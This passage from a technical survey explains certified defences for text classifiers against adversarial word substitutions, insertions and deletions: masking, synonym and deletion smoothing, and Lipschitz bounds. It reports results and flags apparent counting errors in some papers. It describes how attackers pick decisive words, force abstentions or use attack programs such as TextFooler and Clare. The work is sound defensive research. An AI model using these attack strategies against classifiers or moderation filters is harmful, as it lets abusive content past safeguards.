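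Finally, all of these methods need the model's weights, which the makers of GPT-5 and Claude don't publish. Majority voting over altered copies needs only the model's answers, so its proof doesn't require the weights or depend on the number of layers.

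## Voting over copies with masked or replaced words

Randomized smoothing has the original model, called the base model, answer many randomly altered copies of a prompt. It treats the majority vote over those answers as a new model, called the smoothed model. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used this idea to certify a classifier built on BERT, for which interval bounds had produced no usable results.

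The method works because changing one word of the prompt can change only a limited share of the votes. If each copy contains only a tenth of the prompt's words, changing one word affects only a tenth of the copies, so a label with a large enough lead still wins. This limit allows a worst-case certificate for the smoothed model, which sampling can't provide for the base model.

### The procedure

1. Draw a small batch of altered copies, run the base model on each, and note the most common answer. This is the label to certify.
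2. Draw a fresh, larger batch and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the label's true vote share, meaning its share over all possible copies.
4. Subtract the most that an allowed change to the prompt could take away from that share. If the result is still above one half, issue the certificate. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the first step picks the label with the highest count, and part of its lead may be luck. Reusing the same votes would make the bound too high.

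Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described this procedure for images, building on earlier work that had proved weaker guarantees. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and used 100 copies in the first batch and 100,000 in the second. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which no other certified method had worked, one of their models reached a certified accuracy of 49% against changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

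Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words because they are discrete. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid pixels instead of adding noise to them. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 random pixels per copy and certified over half of the test images against any change to eight pixels. Their proof relies only on counting positions, so it applies to text almost unchanged.

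### How far masking lets a vote move

Each copy of an n-word prompt keeps s words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask symbol. An adversary then changes d words of the prompt. If the kept positions include none of the changed words, the copies made from the original and changed prompts are identical, so the base model gives them the same vote. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can produce a different vote.

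There are C(n, s) ways to choose the kept words, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid all the changed words. The adversary can therefore affect this share of the copies:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

In the worst case, all of these copies voted for the correct label before the change and vote for its rival afterwards. The correct label's share of the votes then drops from p to p − Δ. With two labels, the correct label still wins if p − Δ > ½. This condition is the same whichever d words the adversary picks, and whether the replacements are synonyms, misspellings or gibberish, because Δ depends only on n, s and d.

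Suppose a prompt has 50 words and each copy keeps five. A given word then appears in a tenth of the copies, so Δ = 0.100 for one changed word. For two changed words, Δ is 1 − (45·44)/(50·49) = 0.192, and for three it is 0.276. If the lower bound on the correct label's vote share is 0.75, two changed words can reduce it to 0.558, which is still above one half. Three could reduce it to 0.474, so the prompt is certified for at most two changed words.

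The vote share that the lower bound must exceed depends heavily on s. The table gives this share for a 50-word prompt and two labels.

| Words kept | One changed word | Two | Three | Most words any vote could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.560 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.776 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.863 | 0.996 | 3 |
| 25 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0 |

With half the words kept, a single changed word appears in half the copies, so Δ is 0.5 and even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction. Certifying against a one-word change therefore requires masking more than half the prompt. Keeping only one word would give by far the best certificates if the model could still answer the question, but it usually can't.

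The number of copies also affects how many changed words can be certified. If 75 of 100 copies vote for the correct label, the 95% lower bound on its share is only about 0.67, which is enough to certify the prediction against one changed word but not two. If 750 of 1,000 copies do, the bound rises to about 0.73, which is enough for two.

With more than two labels, a label can win with less than half the votes. Levine and Feizi give a second condition that requires the top label's share to lead each rival's by more than 2Δ, because a changed copy can move a vote from the top label to a rival. Suppose the shares are 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%, and Δ is 0.1 for one changed word and 0.192 for two. The one-half rule certifies nothing, because 0.6 − 0.1 is not more than 0.5. The second condition certifies two words, because the lead of 45 points is more than twice 0.192. However, it needs bounds on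 all the shares to hold at the same time, which makes each bound looser.

### RanMASK and its reported results

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the masking vote to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* and called the method RanMASK. Their base model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained to fill in masked words, and they trained it further on heavily masked examples. They tested 1,000 texts from AG News, a set of news items sorted into four topics and averaging about 43 words, and 1,000 from SST-2, the two-label version of the film-review sentences used for BuFFeT. For each text, they used 1,000 masked copies to predict the label and 5,000 to certify the prediction at 95% confidence.

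They report a median rather than certified accuracy at a fixed radius. The median is the largest number of changed words for which at least half the texts are answered correctly and certified. A median of five means certified accuracy at radius five is at least 50%.

| Share of words masked | AG News accuracy (%) | AG News median | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
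| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

These medians are probably too high, for two separate reasons.

Zeng and colleagues added a factor called β to the bound, so that the correct label's overall vote share p falls by at most βΔ instead of Δ. β is the probability that a copy votes for the correct label, given that it keeps at least one changed word. The inequality is right because the correct label can only lose votes it already had. But β depends on which words the adversary changes, which nobody knows in advance. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen words, found that the average was very close to p, and used p in its place.

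An adversary chooses words deliberately. In the 50-word example with a vote share of 0.75, the estimated rule subtracts 0.75 × 0.276 from the vote share, leaving 0.543, so it certifies three changed words. But suppose that every copy containing any of three particular words votes for the correct label. Those copies make up 27.6% of the total. If the adversary changes these three words and flips all of those votes, the correct label is left with 47.4% and loses. This could plausibly happen with a film review that has three strongly positive words. Setting β to 1, as Levine and Feizi's bound does, avoids the problem.

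The other reason is that the reported medians are higher than the condition for a certificate allows. With p in place of β, that condition is at best p(1 − Δ) > ½. For one changed word, 1 − Δ is the share of words masked, so no text can be certified for even one word when the masking rate is 40%. Yet the reported median at 40% is one word on both datasets, and on SST-2 it is also one at 20%. A possible explanation is that the published pseudocode increases d, the number of changed words, until the condition fails and then returns that value instead of the last one that passed.

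If the experiments ran the procedure as printed, every reported median is one too high. The main results would drop from five words to four on AG News and from two to one on SST-2, and the estimated β would still need correcting. For a 43-word text with four words kept, the rule using the estimated β certifies four changed words when the vote share exceeds 0.75, while the worst-case rule requires 0.83. *MaskPure* (2024), which has a language model fill in the masked words before classification, estimates β in the same way and reports a median of one word at a masking rate of 10%, so its figures seem to have the same problem.

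### Replacing words instead of hiding them

SAFER keeps every position in the text but swaps the words at random. It uses two different lists for each word, which are easy to confuse:

- The synonym set contains the replacements an attacker may use. Ye and colleagues included words whose vectors in GloVe, a standard table of word embeddings, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's.
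- The perturbation set contains the words from which the smoothed model draws its random copies. It holds up to K words, with K = 100 by default.

The proof requires the perturbation sets of two synonyms to overlap. If the attacker replaces "good" with "great", the smoothed model draws that word from the perturbation set of "great" instead of the set for "good". When each set has 100 words and they share 95, each shared word is equally likely to be drawn from either set, so the attacker can affect only the other 5% of draws.

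The model draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between word i's perturbation set and that of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. If the attacker may change every word, a copy falls inside all the overlaps with probability o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ or more, and any label's vote share can move by at most

q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ.

The text is certified if the correct label leads its closest rival by more than 2q. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the two labels' vote shares alone. With 20 words and an overlap of 0.99 at each, q is 0.18, so if there are only two labels, the correct one needs just over 68% of the vote. With an overlap of 0.95 at each, q is 0.64 and no vote share is large enough to certify the text.

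SAFER still works on film reviews, which run to a few hundred words, because of how it builds the perturbation sets. It first groups all words connected by a chain of synonyms, so if "good" is a synonym of "great" and "great" of "superb", all three belong to one group. If a group has fewer than K words, the whole group is the perturbation set for every word in it. The overlap is then 1, so swapping one member for another doesn't change the vote. Only words in groups of K or more words contribute to q.

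With a larger K, more groups fit completely, but the copies also contain words that are less similar. The table shows this trade-off for a small convolutional network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative.

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

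At K = 1,000, nearly every correct answer was also certified, but far fewer answers were correct. The default, K = 100, gave the best certified accuracy.

The two interval-bound methods of 2019 had reached 79.74% and 78.74% on IMDB, so the improvement with the small network was modest. Switching to BERT gave a larger gain, raising certified accuracy to 87.35%. An ordinary BERT classifier was 91% accurate on clean text and 20.1% accurate under one standard attack. On Amazon product reviews with five labels, SAFER certified 24.92%, and the interval methods certified 14.00% and 12.36%. All these tests let the attacker replace every word at once. They used 5,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 99%, so with two labels the measured lead must exceed 2q by about 4.6 points.

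SAFER and RanMASK certify against different changes, so their certified accuracies can't be compared directly. SAFER allows every word to change, provided each replacement is on its synonym list, while RanMASK allows only a few words to change but doesn't restrict the replacements. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender can't dictate which synonyms an attacker uses, and they point to attacks that use BERT to generate replacements as they go. This is a fair criticism of SAFER as a defence against a determined attacker, but a list of ordinary synonyms may better describe the threat for someone who wants to know whether a prompt survives ordinary rewording.

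Both certificates compare texts position by position, so neither covers deleting a word, which shifts every word after it. The next section describes methods that cover deletions.

Researchers still use these schemes. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the vote to large language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the masking vote to models that rank documents for a search query.

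### The certificate belongs to the vote

These proofs apply only to the vote, not to the base model. If someone certifies a prompt using 5,000 masked copies and then sends the prompt to the base model, the certificate doesn't cover the reply. A single typo might change the base model's answer even though it would not change the vote.

The standard reply is to deploy the smoothed model itself, so that the certified system is the one in use. This is reasonable for a spam filter or content classifier whose owner controls the whole system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how reliable an existing chatbot is in normal use.

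Deployment also brings back sampling error, because the certificate concerns the share of votes over all possible copies, but a deployed model draws only some of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the model abstain when the vote counts for the top two labels are too close. With a failure probability of 0.1%, their ImageNet model abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

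Those were ordinary images, and an attacker can do more damage. Cohen and colleagues point out that someone who can't change the winning label may still be able to bring the vote close to a tie. In the 50-word example, two changed words could reduce the correct label's share from 75% to 55.8%. The certificate guarantees that the correct label still wins when all possible copies are counted. But a system that draws 100 copies and requires significance at the 5% level would abstain about five times out of six, and with 1,000 copies about one time in twenty. A forced abstention may be a nuisance if a moderation filter passes undecided messages to a person, but it helps the attacker as much as a wrong answer if the filter lets them through.

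Voting can also make a model look more robust than it is. Zeng and colleagues attacked several versions of a BERT classifier on AG News with TextFooler, a program that tries word substitutions and measures how the model's scores change. With only 5% of the words masked, RanMASK's accuracy under attack was 68.6% when it took a majority vote, but 13.2% when it averaged the copies' logits instead. The same switch from voting to averaging reduced SAFER's accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1%.

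They explain that nearly all lightly altered copies vote the same way, so the vote count barely changes when the attacker tries a substitution, and the attacker can't use it to find which words matter. A different attack might not need that information. At a masking rate of 5%, the masking bound can't certify robustness to even one changed word, so the 68.6% was measured against particular attacks and isn't guaranteed against others.

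### Masking and meaning

A certificate for one word requires hiding more than half the text, and certificates for several words require hiding most of it. Whether a model can still classify what remains depends on the task. A news item about football contains many words that reveal its topic, and a few of them usually stay visible. On AG News, accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 91.1% as the masking rate rose from 40% to 90%. On SST-2, where the sentiment often depends on one or two words, accuracy with 90% of words masked was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

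Light masking may improve accuracy. On the IMDB reviews, which average 255 words, masking 30% of the words raised accuracy from 91.5% to about 93%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that masking stops the model from relying on irrelevant words. But at 30% the masking bound can't certify robustness to any word changes.

Proponents suggest two ways to deal with the loss of meaning. One is to train the base model on masked text first, as RanMASK does, but someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do this. The other is to repair the copies before giving them to the model, which a later section covers.

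Neither reply works when the answer depends on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text in which "love" is the only word that expresses a sentiment. Suppose the base model is always right when a copy contains "love" and picks each of the two labels half the time when it doesn't. If each copy keeps 30% of the words, the correct label gets every vote from the 30% of copies that contain "love" and half the votes from the rest, for a total of 65%. A certificate for one changed word requires more than 80%. In general, if each copy keeps a share r of the words, the correct label gets ½ + r/2 of the votes but needs more than ½ + r, so no masking rate can certify this text.

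A smoothed model should not earn a certificate for "I love this film", because changing "love" to "hate" reverses the right answer. Hamming distance ignores meaning, so the certificate would guarantee that the model also calls "I hate this film" positive. For some texts, a larger certified radius is therefore evidence of a worse model.

Zeng and colleagues changed their definitions to deal with this. Their 2021 preprint (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues) stated the theorem for every text that differs from the original in at most d words. The 2023 version, which has the same title, restricts the theorem to changes that preserve the right label, and leaves human judges to decide whether a change qualifies. This makes the claim more sensible, but the proof still uses only the number of changed words. The certified prediction therefore stays the same on every text within d word changes of the original,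 including those where it ought to change.

SAFER avoids most of this by allowing only listed synonyms, and it processes the GloVe vectors to push antonyms apart. But choosing synonyms by vector similarity will still let through some bad pairs, and a pair that is fine in one sentence may change the meaning of another. The masking certificate suits topic classification better, because replacing two or three words rarely turns a sports report into business news.

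Very short texts are also hard to certify. If a text has two words, each copy can keep at most one, so one changed word affects half the copies and certification is impossible. Certifying a three-word text against one changed word requires a vote share above 83%. Most prompts are much longer, but the part that matters may be short. For example, masking can easily hide all of a three-word question at the end of a page of instructions.

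### The cost in queries

RanMASK runs the base model on 6,000 copies of each text, so a test set of 1,000 texts takes six million runs. That was practical with RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards. With a large commercial model billed per query, certifying a single prompt would cost thousands of times as much as answering it.

Certification needs many more copies than prediction, so the owner of a system might certify only a sample of prompts. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. The copies are independent of one another, so a system can process them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

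The number of copies needed for a certificate depends mostly on how close the vote is to the threshold. In the 50-word example with five words kept, nine copies that all vote for the correct label are enough to certify two changed words at 95% confidence, and 19 are enough at 99.9%. Certifying six changed words, the maximum possible in this example, takes 237 unanimous copies at 95% confidence. A prompt with a vote share just above the threshold may need many thousands. Someone who mainly wants to certify the easy prompts could therefore fix a much smaller sample in advance and abstain on the close cases.

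In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with minimal loss. That would reduce the 100,000 copies Cohen and colleagues used to between 100 and 1,000. The text methods already used only 5,000 or 6,000, so their reduction would probably be smaller. Even with 100 copies, a certified answer would take a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary one.

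## Certifying against inserted, deleted and reordered words

The masking vote covers changed words but not added ones. A masked copy of "Preacher said hello" that shows only the last two words has three positions: a mask, "said" and "hello". If someone adds "Then" at the front, every masked copy of the new prompt has four positions, so none matches a copy of the original. The masking proof relies on copies that the two prompts share. Without any, the base model could vote differently on every new copy, so a single inserted word voids even a certificate that covered six changed words.

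*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) shows a spam email that an attack program called Clare altered by adding words. The altered email is only two edits away from the original, but no certificate based on Hamming distance covers it.

### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Random deletion smoothing removes words from each copy and closes the gaps. The copy "said hello" can come from either version of the prompt, because its words' original positions are lost. RS-Del introduced the technique in 2023 for detecting malicious software, with two possible labels. CERT-ED applies it to text and extends the proof to any number of labels. The procedure otherwise differs from masking only in the limit on how far a change can move the vote.

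Suppose each word is deleted independently with probability p, and an attacker replaces r words of the prompt. We can make copies of the old and new prompts in pairs, deleting the same positions from both. If all r changed words disappear, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. This happens with probability pʳ, so a label's vote share can move by at most

1 − pʳ.

With p = 0.9, three substitutions can move at most 1 − 0.729 = 0.271 of the vote. If there are two labels and the correct one has a share of 0.80, it keeps at least 0.529 and still wins. Four substitutions can move 0.344, which could reduce the correct label's share to 0.456. The prompt is therefore certified for three substitutions but not four. Masking gave almost the same limit in the 50-word example (0.276 for three changed words), so deletion's guarantee against substitutions is no weaker here, and it also covers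 changes of length.

If r words are inserted into a prompt, a copy of the new prompt loses all of them with probability pʳ. The result is an ordinary copy of the old prompt, so the correct label's share is at least pʳμ, where μ is its share for the old prompt.

If an edit deletes r words, a random copy of the old prompt also lacks all r of them with probability pʳ. Copies that lack them are distributed like copies of the new prompt. At worst, all the wrong votes on the old prompt came from these copies, so the share of wrong votes on the new prompt is at most (1 − μ)/pʳ.

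| Edits to the prompt | Condition for two labels | Most edits at μ = 0.80, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r substitutions | μ − (1 − pʳ) > ½ | 3 |
| r insertions | μpʳ > ½ | 4 |
| r deletions | 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ > ½ | 8 |

Substitutions do the most damage because each one removes a word and adds another but counts as a single edit. The correct label can lose votes that depended on the old word, while its rival gains votes that depend on the new one. Since nobody knows which edits an attacker will choose, CERT-ED uses the substitution limit for every mixture of edits. With μ₁ as a lower bound on the winner's share and μ₂ as an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

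r = ⌊log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In other words, the winner's lead must be more than 2(1 − pʳ). If the shares are 70% and 20%, the lead of 50 points certifies two edits at p = 0.9.

The same scheme covers reordering, but it certifies fewer moves than it could. Moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so a radius of three guarantees safety against only one moved word. Applying the pairing argument directly would cover three. The two prompts give identical copies whenever the moved word disappears, so each move can shift at most 1 − p of the vote, the same as one substitution.

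Small format changes can also use up the radius quickly. Changing all five labels in the parrot prompt from the style "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-" takes five substitutions if spaces separate the words. At p = 0.9, the correct answer then needs more than 91% of the vote, which a language model that sees only a tenth of the story will probably struggle to reach.

### CERT-ED against the masking vote

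Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK using the same RoBERTa base model, trained further on altered texts. Both methods used 1,000 copies to predict a label and 4,000 to certify it at 95% confidence. The researchers tested both on AG News, IMDB, spam emails (SpamAssassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). The table gives each method's accuracy on clean text and its median certified radius.

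| Dataset | Average words | Deletion or masking rate | RanMASK accuracy (%) | CERT-ED accuracy (%) | RanMASK median | CERT-ED median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 93.91 | 93.33 | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 86.87 | 88.26 | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 97.65 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 97.91 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 90.10 | 92.07 | 7 | 8 |

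CERT-ED's medians are similar to RanMASK's, but they cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast, because shortened copies take less time to process. RanMASK did better on short text. On AG News at a rate of 90%, its median was four and CERT-ED's was three. Masking preserves the text's length and the spacing between the visible words, which may help when only four words are left.

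These reruns also fit the suspicion that RanMASK's original results contain a counting error, but they don't prove it, because the training setups differed. Zeng and colleagues reported medians of three and five on AG News at masking rates of 80% and 90%, whereas the reruns gave two and four, exactly one lower in both cases.

To compare certificates that use different distances, Huang and colleagues count the texts that each one covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. On SatNews, the median CERT-ED certificate covers at least 10⁵⁴·⁷⁶ texts and the median RanMASK certificate 10⁴⁷·⁰⁹, a difference of nearly eight orders of magnitude. The difference in radius, eight edits instead of seven, is a more useful guide, because allowing one more edit to a text of this length multiplies the count by a million or more, and nearly all of the extra texts are nonsense that nobody would write.

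The certificates didn't predict performance against real attacks very well. At a rate of 90%, CERT-ED beat RanMASK on all five datasets against the three attacks that substitute words or alter characters. Results were mixed against Clare and BAE-I, which can insert words. On AG News, CERT-ED kept 67.9% accuracy under Clare, while RanMASK, which has no guarantee against insertions, kept 77.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to CERT-ED's speed, which let Clare send it an average of 8,891 queries within the limit of ten minutes per attack, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment with equal numbers of queries.

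### Matching the deletion rate to the length

The deletion rate limits the radius. Even with a unanimous vote, pʳ must exceed one half, so at most six edits can be certified at a rate of 90% and at most 13 at a rate of 95%. On SpamAssassin and LUN, CERT-ED's median radius was six, the maximum for its deletion rate, so at least half of those texts might have had a larger certified radius at a higher rate.

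But a higher deletion rate can leave too little of a short text to classify. At 90%, a 20-word review has two words left on average, and 12% of its copies are empty. A 1,000-word review still has about 100 words left, probably more than the classifier needs. A single rate is therefore too high for some texts and too low for others.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words n. In their experiments it was

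ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest allowed rate and k is the average number of words to keep from a long text. With p_min = 0.9 on IMDB, k is 23. Reviews of up to about 230 words use the fixed rate of 90%, and longer ones keep about 23 words whatever their length. A 1,000-word review gets a rate of 97.7%, at which a unanimous vote could survive 29 substitutions instead of six.

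An adaptive deletion rate makes insertions and deletions harder to handle, because changing the prompt's length changes the rate. Under a fixed rate, once the inserted words are deleted, the rest of the copy has the same distribution as a copy of the original prompt. This no longer holds under an adaptive rate. The probability of keeping one particular set of m words out of n is ψⁿ⁻ᵐ(1 − ψ)ᵐ, and a new rate changes this by a different factor for each m. Copies with few words may become more common and copies with many words rarer, so the votes can shift even if the base model treats the inserted word as irrelevant.

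The proof therefore starts from the longest sequence of words that the two prompts share in the same order. It uses only copies made from those words and assumes that the correct votes fall on the copies that lose the most probability. Finding that worst case is a knapsack problem, which means choosing items that reach a required weight at the lowest total value. This one is easy to solve because the change in probability depends only on the number of words kept. A program can sort the copies by size and add them up until they reach the required share of votes, starting with the size that loses the most probability.

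The certificate has to hold for every neighbouring prompt. Because the rate depends only on length, all prompts with the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions have the same bound. For ten edits there are only 66 combinations, and checking them takes less than 5% of the total running time. If the rate depended on the actual words, a program would have to check each neighbouring prompt separately.

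The printed algorithm returns the first radius that fails, but according to the accompanying text it returns the one before. The experiments don't seem to contain this error. With a minimum rate of 50%, the mean radius on IMDB was 0.34. The error would have made it much higher, because 94.64% of answers were correct and nearly all of those would have had a radius of at least one.

### How much the adaptive rate gains

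A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for how many words to keep in each group. It looks for the numbers that give the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a chosen level. That level is 40% for Yelp, where the task is to predict a rating from one to five stars, and 75% for the other datasets. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the mean certified radius.

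| Dataset | CERT-ED, fixed 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel raised the mean radius by between 14% and 32% and lowered accuracy by up to 1.6 points. The gains came mostly from the longest texts, as intended. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but hardly changed it on Yelp. Yelp is hard for all these methods. An unsmoothed classifier reached 69.25% accuracy on it, and the median certified radius was zero.

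Huang and colleagues emphasise an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered, which is five or six more edits by the rough conversion above. They compare AdaptDel+ with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, but a fixed rate of 95% does much better on these datasets. In the 2024 experiments, CERT-ED at 95% had a median radius of about ten on both SpamAssassin and LUN. On LUN its median certificate covered about 10⁶¹ texts, compared with 10⁶⁷ for AdaptDel+, a difference of roughly one edit. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from deleting more words, and a smaller part from adapting the rate to each text.

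The adaptive rate saves time on long texts because their copies become much shorter. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel, 1.8 with AdaptDel+ and 13.3 with RanMASK. AdaptDel was about as robust as CERT-ED against five real attacks, so its larger certificates brought no clear practical advantage there.

### A separate certificate for each kind of change

Text-CRS (2024) also uses smoothing but separates word order from word embeddings. Reordering words changes only the order, replacing a word with a synonym changes only an embedding, and inserting or deleting a word changes both. Text-CRS adds randomness to the order, the embeddings or both, depending on the kind of change, and provides a separate certificate for each kind.

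Treating word order separately is useful because edit distance counts reordering as a very large change. Reversing ten different words takes ten edits, more than any certificate can cover at a deletion rate of 90%. A certificate defined on word order can cover shuffles without also having to cover ten arbitrary replacements.

Text-CRS's certificates for substitution, insertion and deletion bound how far embeddings may move, so they may cover a similar word but not every word in the vocabulary. Each certificate also covers only one kind of change, so none of them covers an attack that inserts one word and replaces another. Huang and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS has a certified radius of zero against arbitrary edits for any text of more than two words, so they left it out of their experiments.

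That verdict is fair if an attacker can write anything, but the narrower guarantee may be enough for someone who cares only about synonyms and reordered words.

### Reading the radius from one run

The methods so far in this section certify a vote and need thousands of runs per prompt. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids sampling. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) Its method, LipsLev, computes a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much one edit can change the margin. If the margin is 7 and G is 3, two edits can lower the margin by at most 6, so the prediction is certified for two edits. In general, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

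LipsLev works with small convolutional classifiers that process text one character at a time. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and applies the same weights at every position. The network then sums the results over all positions and computes the scores from the total. Inserting a character shifts everything after it, but the windows that contain only old characters give the same results as before, and the sum doesn't depend on their positions. So only the few windows near the edit can change the total.

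To turn this into a bound, Abad Rocamora and colleagues need a version of edit distance for the lists of numbers inside the network. They use one in which inserting or deleting a list costs its length as a vector, and replacing one list with another costs the distance between them. They then bound how much each part of the network can stretch this distance:

- For the embeddings, the limit M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
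- For a convolutional layer, the limit M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices in its window, because one changed character passes through each of them in turn.
- For the scores, the limit is the size of the difference between the two labels' final weights, w_y and w_i.

With one convolutional layer, the Lipschitz constant is the product

G = ‖w_y − w_i‖ · M(K) · M(E).

With ordinary training, G is too large to be useful. On SST-2, it ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on how the vectors were measured, and no predictions could be certified. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below, so the margin rounded down is a valid radius. This restriction reduced accuracy on the SST-2 validation set from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. Penalising large values of G instead produced classifiers that either had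 almost no certifiable predictions or gave nearly the same answer to every text.

On AG News, the best LipsLev classifier was 74.80% accurate. Its verified accuracy, the share of texts both classified correctly and certified, was 38.80% for one single-character edit, such as a typo, and 13.93% for two.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every possible single-character edit, up to 85,686 versions of a text, and found that 62.07% of answers were correct and robust. LipsLev therefore failed to certify about 23% of the texts even though they were robust. Testing every pair of edits took too long, but an attack left 46.47% of answers correct, so the true figure for two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%. Interval bounds adapted to insertions and deletions certified 29.10% for one edit and couldn't handle two.

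LipsLev is much faster than the alternatives, taking about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive testing and 32 for the interval method. The interval method was also less accurate than exhaustive testing. LipsLev's certificate applies to the classifier itself and has no sampling error.

On other datasets, the best verified accuracy at two edits was 1.83% for SST-2, 6.80% for IMDB and 75.33% for a set of fake and genuine news articles, though the last figure comes from only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify on both datasets where Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined length, perhaps because one character matters less in a longer text. On AG News, certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228.

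CERT-ED was 93% accurate on AG News and certified its predictions against a median of two whole-word changes, so it is far ahead in both accuracy and the size of the changes covered. But it needs 5,000 runs of a much larger model, and its guarantee holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

### Why attention resists a Lipschitz bound

LipsLev can't simply move to transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. A small example shows why. Suppose one token's query is the number q, and it reads two tokens whose keys and values are B and −B. Softmax gives them weights proportional to exp(qB) and exp(−qB), so the output is

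B · tanh(qB).

Near q = 0, this rises with slope B², so a small change in q changes the output by 100 times as much if B is 10, and by 10,000 times as much if B is 100. Larger vectors therefore make the output more sensitive, whereas the limit on a convolutional layer's sensitivity is the same everywhere.

Attention has local bounds, which hold while the inputs stay within a given region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews several of these and points out that they grow with the size of the input vectors and the length of the text. A real vocabulary is finite, so a model's embeddings stay within some region. But the standard way to bound a whole network is to multiply its layers' bounds, and multiplying 32 large numbers would give a bound far too big to certify anything.

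Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a bound would also have to cover the software that splits the text into tokens. Transformers tend to do poorly on character-level tasks without that software. An inserted word also changes the position of every later word. This shift need not affect a convolutional network, but most transformers use position in their calculations, so it affects how they process the rest of the prompt. Researchers have built modified transformers with bounded constants for images, but those bounds apply to inputs of fixed size. Extending them to edit distance is still an open problem.

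## Cleaning the altered copies before the model reads them

RanMASK and CERT-ED train the base model on damaged text. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do that, but they can repair each damaged copy before the model reads it. The idea comes from computer vision, where Salman and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of an image classifier in 2020.

### What a cleaning step may look at

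The masking proof requires only that the base model give identical masked copies the same vote, whichever prompt they came from. We can therefore treat a cleaning step and the classifier that follows it as a single base model, which takes a masked copy and returns a label. The certificate then applies to the vote of this combined model, with no change to the bound.

This works for any cleaning step whose only input is one masked copy. A program given "Preacher ___ hello" treats it the same way whether the hidden word was "said" or "sad". The proof is valid however badly the program fills the blank, though bad guesses lose votes and so make certificates harder to get.

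*MaskPure* makes this argument for a program that always fills in a given copy the same way, but it also holds if the program makes random choices. A masked copy then leads to each label with a probability that doesn't depend on which prompt the copy came from. The choices only need to be independent from copy to copy, because the Clopper–Pearson bound requires independent votes.

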